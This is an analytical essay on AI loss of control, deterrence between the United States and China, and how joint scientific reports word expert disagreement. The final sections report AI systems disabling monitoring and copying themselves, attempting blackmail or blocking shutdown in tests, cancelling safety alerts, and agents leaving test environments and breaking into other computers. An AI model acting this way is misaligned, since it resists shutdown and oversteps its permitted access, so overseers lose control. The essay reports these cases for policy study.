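# Expert disagreement over AI loss of control and whether rival states can come to share a belief in the danger

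## Loss of control, and why deterrence would need rival states to believe in it

Loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some strategists hope that fear of this outcome will lead the United States and China, which are competing to build the most capable AI, to slow, limit or forgo its development, since a system that escaped control in either country could ruin both. But prominent researchers dispute how likely loss of control is, and they record the dispute openly in their reports to governments.

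The definition comes from the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. It assesses general-purpose AI, the kind that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers a disaster that people could in principle reverse, but only with enormous sacrifice.

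*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. For example, a system might switch off the software that monitors it and copy itself to servers its developer can't reach. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competition pushes them to.

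Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to the active form of loss of control. There is good reason for an argument about deterrence to do the same, because deterrence needs an act to deter. Starting a dangerous AI project is an act at a particular time, and a rival can object to it. A country that gradually comes to depend on its own software does nothing so definite, and its rival may well be becoming dependent too.

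According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control can happen only if AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Someone who doubts that any one of these conditions will be met can therefore doubt that active loss of control will happen. People also use "loss of control" more loosely, for any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. That would include a model that merely surprises its developers, so two officials who both say they worry about loss of control may be worried about different things.

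### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its two fears

Deterring a rival means keeping it from doing something by shaping the risk it expects to run. A threat that the rival doesn't notice or believe therefore doesn't deter it.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a deterrence scheme for AI with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The scheme concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build it, and that the rival, expecting this, would reconsider.

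Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work in practice. They think the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, each generation designing the next. A state that saw a rival attempting one would respond with escalating measures, from covert sabotage to cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, missile strikes. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the resemblance is loose because states under MAIM threaten to disrupt a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. It doesn't matter whether anyone can prove who disrupted the project. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to add talks about red lines, transparency and verification, so that a crude standoff might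 develop over some years into agreements with inspection.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue separately for two fears that could drive a state to such lengths. The first is domination. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that nobody else has, perhaps even neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure the rest. The second is loss of control. During a recursion, with people barely supervising, the state running the project might lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger even its allies. Mazarr pairs the same two fears in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. The phrase "existential threat" tends to blur them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that in national security the phrase can cover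 a country's loss of its powers, which falls short of human extinction.

Only one of these fears depends on believing in loss of control. How much of MAIM would still apply to a government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy?

Much of the case for deterrence holds even if rival states don't believe that AI could escape human control. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for a general audience, describes a scenario in which Beijing is on the verge of superintelligence and American security is in mortal danger "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reaches a similar conclusion by breaking the argument into three premises. China expects that an American monopoly on superintelligence would strip it of nearly all its power; China therefore attacks American AI projects, delaying them by at least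 six months; and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to roughly 25%. The percentages are one analyst's guesses, and the structure of the argument is more reliable than they are. In that structure, a superintelligence escaping American control is only one of several reasons for the first premise, and removing it would not change what any of the three premises states.

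If rival states don't believe in loss of control, they lose more of their reason for restraint than of their reason for sabotage. Fear of domination depends on one side being well ahead, and Delaney notes that if Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its standing. Two countries racing neck and neck would then have little cause to sabotage each other, just when both had most reason to cut corners. (Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a recursion could open a gap very quickly. It might, but both governments would have to believe that contested forecast too.) A leading state that feared losing control of its own project would have a reason to go slowly even if no rival were watching. One that expects to keep control has only saboteurs to worry about, and it can deal with those by hardening its data centres and keeping its secrets better, without slowing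 down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that dominating the world with AI requires somebody to remain in control of the AI. The more likely loss of control is, therefore, the less likely a monopoly of power becomes. This also means that scepticism about loss of control heightens tension between rivals, because a government that dismisses the danger sees AI as a source of power it could use and sees a rival pursuing the same power.

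### Shared-fate deterrence

Shared-fate deterrence is restraint that rests on each rival's belief that a loss of control by either would ruin both. It is supposed to work without threats, because both rivals fear the technology itself.

Nuclear deterrence makes a useful contrast, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts it in a formula. A state weighing a first strike gains a prize worth V if the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, retaliation costs the state D. Mounting the strike costs I either way. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth

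V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is zero, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 100. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize must be worth at least 900. An arsenal that can survive attack pushes π, the chance of success, towards zero, and so deters almost any strike.

Every term on the right-hand side is the attacker's own estimate. In the nuclear case, the damage was easy to estimate well because everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and holding back kept a state reasonably safe. The paper argues that holding back offers no such safety with advanced AI, because if the leader in the race fails to align its system (to make it act as its makers intend), the follower also bears the full cost of ruin, and no threat of retaliation deters the leader.

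The prospect of shared ruin therefore isn't enough to restrain states. A state might fully accept the danger and still decide to build the AI, since it would suffer from a rival's failure anyway. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as being in this position, aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid of coming second. Katzke and Futerman (2025) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Which account is right depends on the odds and the stakes, but the hopeful one requires both sides to believe in the danger.

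Deterrence depends on state belief, the estimate of a danger on which a government acts. This can differ from what the government's scientists think and from what its spokesmen announce. Two rival governments that think loss of control is unlikely will race even if it is in fact quite likely, while two that are terrified of it may well hold back even if the danger is imaginary. The real danger doesn't affect either outcome until it arrives, and by then deterrence is of little use.

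Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that estimate to be low for now. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence about it. This is a prediction and doesn't measure what officials think. Rendall and colleagues add, as a consolation, that a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously is also less likely to start a war to prevent it.

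### From a scientific finding to a state's belief

Before any government acts on a finding about AI, researchers have to pass it to advisers, advisers have to persuade leaders, and each government then has to judge what its rival has come to believe. Expert disagreement can block each of these steps in a different way.

Experts from many countries, including rival states, often pool what they know in a joint scientific report for governments. On the likelihood of loss of control, they report that expert opinion varies greatly. An adviser briefing a government on this finding can accurately say either that "serious scientists think this could end in catastrophe" or that "serious scientists think this is implausible".

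Some of the people who choose which experts to heed have interests of their own. Rendall and colleagues liken American talk of an AI race with China to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat, and they trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry. Because the field is divided, lobbyists for faster development can easily find real sceptics of the danger to cite. The two governments also differ in how closely they are tied to the scientists. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the governments that nominated members of their report's advisory panel, though many of the report's writers work at American universities.

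Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that the argument will pass from advisers to leaders. They write that many analysts in the American security establishment already grasp it, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They may be right, but analysts can be aware of the argument without their president believing it, and the claim about Chinese analysts is an assumption. Delaney is more doubtful, and thinks that a larger share of influential people in China than in America are sceptical that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will ever scale up to superintelligence. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to wonder who would control it.

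Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM can work only if the key people on each side already believe in it, which depends mostly on whether they think their adversary regards AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination. They draw on a worry from nuclear history that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Open disagreement among experts also makes it harder for each government to judge whether the other is sincere. Washington can't see Beijing's private estimate of the danger, so it has to rely on outward signs, including the views of the scientists Beijing listens to. If those scientists are split, a Chinese official who professes alarm may mean it, or may be citing whichever side of the literature would slow America down. Beijing can reason the same way about Washington.

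All of these steps were visible at once before the 2026 summit in Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* recounts a trip that experts made to China to discuss loss of control. During the trip, a newspaper profile of the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems, and confirmed that AI was on the summit's agenda. The experts took this, along with news of a congressional delegation, as a clear signal that engaging China on shared risks served American interests. This showed that Washington was willing to discuss the risks, but gave Beijing very little evidence of how probable Washington thought the danger was.

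Shared-fate deterrence works best with common belief, meaning that each side believes the danger is real, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Suppose two rival anglers, Ann and Ben, are walking toward the one good spot in the middle of a frozen lake, and if the ice gives way under either of them, both will fall in. Each has privately heard that the ice is thin and would gladly turn back if the other did. But Ann doesn't know whether Ben has heard the warning, so she keeps walking in case he does too, and Ben keeps walking for the same reason. Then the ice cracks loudly between them and they look up at each other. They haven't learned much about the ice, but each has now seen the other hear the crack, so they can both go home.

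Governments can create a weaker form of common knowledge by making joint statements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes this as their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks. But either president could endorse it without holding any view on whether AI systems might escape control. A joint scientific report could also help create common knowledge, since both governments can read it and each knows that the other can. At present, though, that common knowledge would include the fact that experts disagree about whether AI will stay under control.

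Candour about the disagreement might weaken restraint by giving each government a reason to doubt the danger, or to doubt that its rival fears it. How much agreement among scientists restraint would need is a separate question. If states will hold back over a modest chance of catastrophe, candour could greatly reduce belief in the danger and still leave enough for restraint. It is also possible that candour would not reduce belief at all, but that there was already too little of it for restraint to work.

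## How joint scientific reports word the disagreement

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England, with the United States and China present, and agreed to support a joint scientific report on advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three editions. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026.

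Two other series of reports have appeared alongside it. Singapore's government invited more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff to a conference in April 2025. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities for safety research drawn from that conference, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updates the list after a second meeting. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the panel's 40 members released their first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

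| Date | Document | Wording on how likely loss of control is | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, Bengio | Three camps: implausible; likely; "low-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | Hard to resolve, because there is no agreed method for assessing likelihood |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | Three camps: implausible; likely; "modest-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | Traced to mixed evidence on future capabilities and on whether systems would use them |
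| 2025 | Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues | Loss of control is among the risks whose severity and likelihood researchers should assess | Drafted to collect points of "broad consensus" |
| February 2026 | Second full edition, Bengio and colleagues | Two camps: implausible; "sufficiently likely" to merit attention | Traced to capabilities, propensities and deployment |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann | AI behaviour that undermines control gives "early warnings" of loss of control | Drafted to collect points of "broad consensus" |
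| July 2026 | Panel report, United Nations | The risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency; no probability | No camps on this question |

### From three camps to two

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues introduce the dispute in the same words as in 2025, but they list two groups of experts instead of three. In 2024 and 2025, one group thought loss of control implausible, another thought it likely, and a third gave it a low or modest chance but wanted governments to consider it because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition lists only those who find it implausible and those who think it likely enough to merit attention, given how bad it could be.

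Suppose one researcher puts the probability of loss of control at 2% and another at 60%. The 2025 edition would have put them in different camps. The 2026 edition puts them in the same camp if both think the danger deserves attention, so readers can't see that they disagree about how likely it is. The editors may have made this change only to save space, but a government deciding whether to race would want to know about that disagreement.

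The label of the old third camp had already changed once, from "low-likelihood" in Bengio's interim report to "modest-likelihood" eight months later. It's tempting to read this as growing alarm. But the writers attach no percentage to either word, so nobody can tell whether opinion moved or only the phrasing did. (The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by fixing what its words mean. Its "likely" is a probability of at least 66%.)

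It also matters which event the experts disagree about. The *International AI Safety Report* described disagreement over active loss of control "in the next several years". The 2026 chapter sets no such time limit, and its fullest account of the two sides concerns whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Someone could think it quite likely that an AI system will escape its developers for good, but very unlikely that this would kill everyone. Bengio allowed for that view in 2024 when he compared such systems to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Shared-fate deterrence requires each government to fear ruin, and an official who hears only that experts disagree about "loss of control" can't tell whether they disagree about AI escaping or about the ruin that might follow.

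The joint reports have become more specific about why experts disagree. The 2024 report mostly attributed the disagreement to the lack of an agreed method. The 2025 report traced it to AI's future capabilities and how AI would use them, and the 2026 report added deployment. A government official can therefore ask a sceptical adviser which of these three conditions they doubt, then watch for evidence about it.

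An expert's estimate of the danger can also mislead anyone who borrows it, because it depends on how AI is deployed. Bengio noted in 2024 that views on AI's future risks often differ because people expect society to take different precautions. One argument that Bengio and colleagues attribute to the doubters is that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An expert who reasons this way is assuming that AI will be monitored carefully. If a government takes the low estimate as permission to race, and then cuts back on monitoring to go faster, the estimate no longer applies to it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that if avoiding loss of control takes a lot of safety work, intense competition may lower the chance that anyone does enough of it.

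In all three editions, the writers agreed on one judgement about likelihood, that the AI systems of the day posed no significant risk of loss of control. In February 2026 they saw "early signs" of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. A government that wants to develop AI quickly can quote this reassuring judgement as easily as a worried one can quote the warnings. But the judgement dates quickly. Bengio and colleagues also reported that the length of task AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

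### A finding that sceptics can accept

The UN panel's mandate is "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its members do this for economics, setting estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years beside a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. On loss of control, the panel's text doesn't describe opposing camps or give a probability.

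The members write in their summary, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." They add that there are no "scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. They list keeping agents controllable among the "unsolved problems" in the security chapter, and again call the methods for it underdeveloped in the governance chapter. In the chapter on the science of AI, they expect self-improving agents in the long term but don't estimate the chance that people will lose control of them.

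The panel does not estimate the likelihood of losing control, but its members describe what would increase it. They write that the risk grows significantly as people grant systems more agency, and that it also rises if AI speeds up its own development, since people would find it hard to control systems that might outsmart them. A significant increase could mean a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from 10% to 50%. The phrase "losing control of one or more AI agents" is also imprecise, because in that passage the members do not specify how hard it would be to regain control, which is the test that separates a catastrophe from a brief problem at a software company.

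The United Nations panel was charged with documenting disagreement, but its report leaves out the dispute over loss of control. Its members certainly knew of the dispute, since Bengio is one of their two co-chairs and they cite the 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues in the sentence that names loss of control as a prominent risk. They also list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, from labour markets to the AI supply chain, and loss of control isn't among them. The list gives only examples and the report is preliminary, so the omission is weak evidence for anything. Perhaps they thought the dispute less useful to governments than the gap in methods, or perhaps 40 people could agree on the gap but not on how to describe the dispute. Still, a minister who read only the United Nations report could come away unaware that some experts think the whole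 scenario implausible.

The panel's main finding is that no known method assures control of highly autonomous AI. Before the panel, Bengio reported in 2024 that no known method provides strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI, a broader claim that includes harms such as bias and fraud. The Singapore drafters made a similar claim and later sharpened it. Tegmark and colleagues wrote that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks", which is true of almost any technology. A year later, Casper and Mindermann wrote that it "does not adequately cover some severe risks".

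Experts can accept this finding however likely they think a disaster is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever become autonomous enough to escape can still agree that nobody knows how to control such a system, just as a doctor can agree that there is no vaccine for an animal virus while doubting that it will ever infect people. Scientists from rival countries can therefore easily agree that there is no guarantee of control. This also limits what a government can infer from their agreement, because the finding is compatible with both a tiny and a large chance of disaster.

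Whether expert disagreement favours restraint depends on how a government makes decisions. Regulators of aircraft and medicines require the maker to prove that a product is safe. A government that treated advanced AI this way would have to stop, since nobody can supply that proof. A government that weighed the odds of disaster against the odds of falling behind a rival would still not know the odds of disaster. Governments seldom hold their own strategic projects to the standard they set for drug companies, so in a race they seem more likely to weigh the odds than to demand proof of safety.

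### Who controlled the wording, and what members endorsed

For a government trying to learn what its rival's scientists think, the rules of authorship matter as much as the text.

Bengio has been ultimately responsible for all three editions of the international report, and independent writers have had full discretion over the content. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. In 2024 Bengio and the secretariat tried to bring the panel's members to a consensus, and any member who still disagreed could have a note of it printed at the back. Only Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, did so, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative" and might lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did.

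China's member of that panel was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the American member was Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Neither added a note, which is weak evidence that both could accept the passage on loss of control. It was still valuable for common belief, because each government could see that the other's nominee had been given the chance to object. But the disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions states that the text does not represent the views of the governments, the chair or any individual contributor, so taken literally, the description of the three camps was nobody's stated opinion.

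Even that evidence has since weakened. Neither full edition lists a page for differing views in its table of contents. The 2026 panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. Zeng and Khan both sat on the panel again in 2025, but no American nominee is listed in 2026, so Beijing can no longer point to an American official who read the chapter and let it pass. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company reviewed the 2026 edition. Individual scientists from both countries are still involved. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese computer scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have been senior advisers to every edition.

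An assessment of this kind can show a government how wide the range of expert opinion is, but its summaries of the camps don't include how many experts are in each or their nationalities. The wording could be the same if most Chinese experts thought loss of control implausible and most American experts thought it likely, or the reverse. For shared-fate deterrence, either situation is very different from one in which each country's experts are evenly split.

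The Singapore documents show more about who took part than about what they believe. An eight-member planning committee that included Russell, Zhang and Bengio drafted the 2025 text and revised it after several rounds of comments from participants. The 2026 steering committee had 14 members, including Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research institutes. By 2026 employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei had joined them, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All contributed as individuals. Two people from an institute attached to China's industry ministry also took part, but the list includes no American federal agency.

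Having such a wide range of competitors behind one text gives each government good reason to think that the other's engineers take the subject seriously. Casper and Mindermann include loss of control among the areas where research is most urgent, and call for clear red lines on AI's ability and tendency to undermine control. But people can agree that a question needs research precisely because they disagree about the answer. The drafters also set out to gather points of broad consensus, which tends to leave out disputes. The text is therefore good evidence that its contributors share priorities, but poor evidence that they agree on how likely loss of control is.

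The UN panel's members also had full discretion over their text and serve in a personal capacity. They include two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. According to the United Nations, the report reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The members themselves affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The US government can therefore conclude that Song and Wang accept the report in general, but not that either accepts the sentence about missing control methods. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, so the panel has no authority to examine either government's fear that it or its rival will lose control of a military system.

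### One text with signatures

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produce short joint statements that record no dissent and describe no opposing camps. Chinese and Western scientists have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023, and participants have signed one statement after each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI development, including one that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist.

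A signed statement attaches a claim to a person, which an assessment cannot do. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. When he signs a warning about catastrophe, American officials learn that at least one eminent scientist in China will say this in public under his own name. Chinese officials learn the same about Russell. Each side can also see that the other side's scientists have read the same words, which brings the statements closer to creating common belief than anything in the assessments does.

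These statements are much weaker evidence of what scientists in either country generally think. People who find loss of control implausible have little reason to travel to a meeting about preventing it, and they can decline to sign without anyone hearing of it. The wording also makes agreement easier. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept "could be catastrophic", so even a unanimous statement can conceal much of the disagreement described in the 2025 report. A signature also doesn't commit a government. An official in Washington might reasonably wonder whether the Chinese signatories influence Beijing's policy, merely have Beijing's permission to attend, or speak only for themselves.

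Readers may also count the same experts several times, because the reports involve many of the same people and draw on one another. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the Venice meeting. Bengio also chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, and all four sat on the committee behind the 2026 Singapore document. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead for the first two editions of the international report and a lead writer in Singapore. Tegmark and colleagues drew their research priorities partly from the international report, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. Such overlap is unavoidable in a small field and doesn't make the warnings wrong. But a government that already knows what these four think learns little from seeing their names on another document. It would learn far more from the signature of a prominent Chinese or American scientist known to doubt the danger.

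## What the experts disagree about, and which points new evidence has moved

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that people could lose control of AI. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

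Experts disagree about whether AI systems will meet the three conditions for active loss of control: capability, tendency and opportunity. Evidence from 2026 has moved the argument about capability a long way, but has moved the other two much less.

### Whether AI will be capable enough

LeCun said at a forum in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He thinks AI needs an entirely new design before it can understand the physical world and predict what will happen in it. He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over.

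Mathematics and software are a large exception, and they make up most of the work in AI research and in breaking into computers. A system that couldn't do household chores might still be able to copy itself to a server on another continent.

LeCun's argument about gradual progress is harder to answer. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, a system that can escape will follow one that nearly could, and people will have had a warning. Hinton worries about AI that improves itself. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, quotes him saying that AI systems might escape control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". If AI did most of the research, several generations might arrive in the time people now take to study one. LeCun and Hinton could agree that progress comes in steps and still disagree about whether people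 would have time to react between one step and the next.

Zeng Yi, who was China's nominee to the advisory panel of the 2024 joint report, has an equally low opinion of what current AI understands, but its lack of understanding alarms him. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* transcribes a discussion that Senator Sanders held on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, where Zeng spoke by video. Zeng called today's AI a powerful information-processing system that doesn't know what people mean by love. For that reason, he said, nobody can tell when or how it will hurt us, and even a misunderstanding of present-day AI could cause a catastrophe. When Sanders asked whether Andrew Yao was exaggerating in saying that AI poses "existential risks", Zeng sided with Yao.

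China has doubters too, though the best-known doubts are about capability. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argued in a 2017 essay that AI trained on huge amounts of data resembles a parrot, which repeats what it hears, and that researchers should try to build a crow, which works out new problems for itself. This fits Delaney's impression that influential people in China are especially sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. Someone who holds that view may still fear AI built in a different way.

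It is much harder to name a prominent Chinese scientist who dismisses loss of control as flatly as LeCun does. That may only reflect who gets invited to events like Sanders's. American officials who learn about Chinese opinion from such events are likely to overestimate how worried Chinese scientists are.

### What the time horizons show

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long periods, which was one of their main reasons for thinking that loss of control wasn't imminent. Nine months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

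METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

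where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. A task of length h has an even chance of success. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

The 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and METR warns against reading it as the time an AI can run unsupervised. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people would. So the new figure doesn't directly refute the February judgement, but it does undermine the reason for it. A typical long task in METR's set is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault, and a model that can finish such a task has much of the persistence that autonomous operation requires.

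The pace at which horizons grow matters more than their current level. When they doubled every seven months, the rate Bengio and colleagues gave in February, they grew a little more than threefold in a year. Doubling every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. Another year at that rate would bring horizons of about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Several outsiders have checked how far to trust these numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models of 2026 are well past that easier range. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check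 of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Specialist forecasters have struggled to keep up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because one model had already reached roughly 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours). The November figure was close to her original guess, but METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so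 the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

AI is still weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's more open-ended tests. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and one of the leading doubters, said the results didn't surprise him. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

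Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in those companies' own work with the horizons that other analysts extrapolate from benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. This is evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as "AI can do any job that takes three days".

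The new evidence is less reassuring about whether an AI could escape. AI does best where a computer can check the answer automatically, because developers can then train it on millions of attempts. Breaking into a machine is this kind of task, since the login either succeeds or fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Staying free for months while people hunt for it would require something more like judgement, and the doubters still have a good case there. LeCun's claim that AI isn't smart enough to control humanity may well be true of every current system, but the claim that AI can't work through a long technical problem by itself is out of date.

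Evidence about AI speeding up its own development would matter most to Hinton's argument, but it is harder to judge. METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion.) METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

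This is a problem for shared-fate deterrence. Anyone can rerun METR's public analysis, so the American and Chinese governments can both see the growth in time horizons and know that the other can see it too. But Chinese scientists and most American ones cannot examine what Anthropic redacted. Beijing would have to trust an account that the company edited to withhold information from rivals, at the point where the danger is supposed to become acute.

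### Whether AI would act against its operators

A highly capable AI poses a danger of active loss of control only if it doesn't always do what its operators want. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives the classic argument that this could happen. A machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to dislike anyone, and it applies more to machines that are better at planning.

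By the end of 2025 researchers had seen behaviour like this in tests. Goldstein describes an Anthropic model that attempted blackmail when faced with shutdown, and an OpenAI model that wrote code to block its own shutdown. In another test, researchers gave sixteen models a story in which an executive who planned to shut them down was trapped in a server room, and many of them cancelled the safety alert that would have brought help. In December 2025 Bengio wrote of "deceptive and self-preserving behaviors emerging in advanced models". A doubter could reasonably answer that the testers had written melodramatic scenarios and the models had produced the behaviour those stories called for.

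That answer became harder to give in 2026. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that agents under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted beyond their developers' intent. Some left their test environments, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into other organisations' computers. The people who reported this behaviour had not set out to stage an escape.

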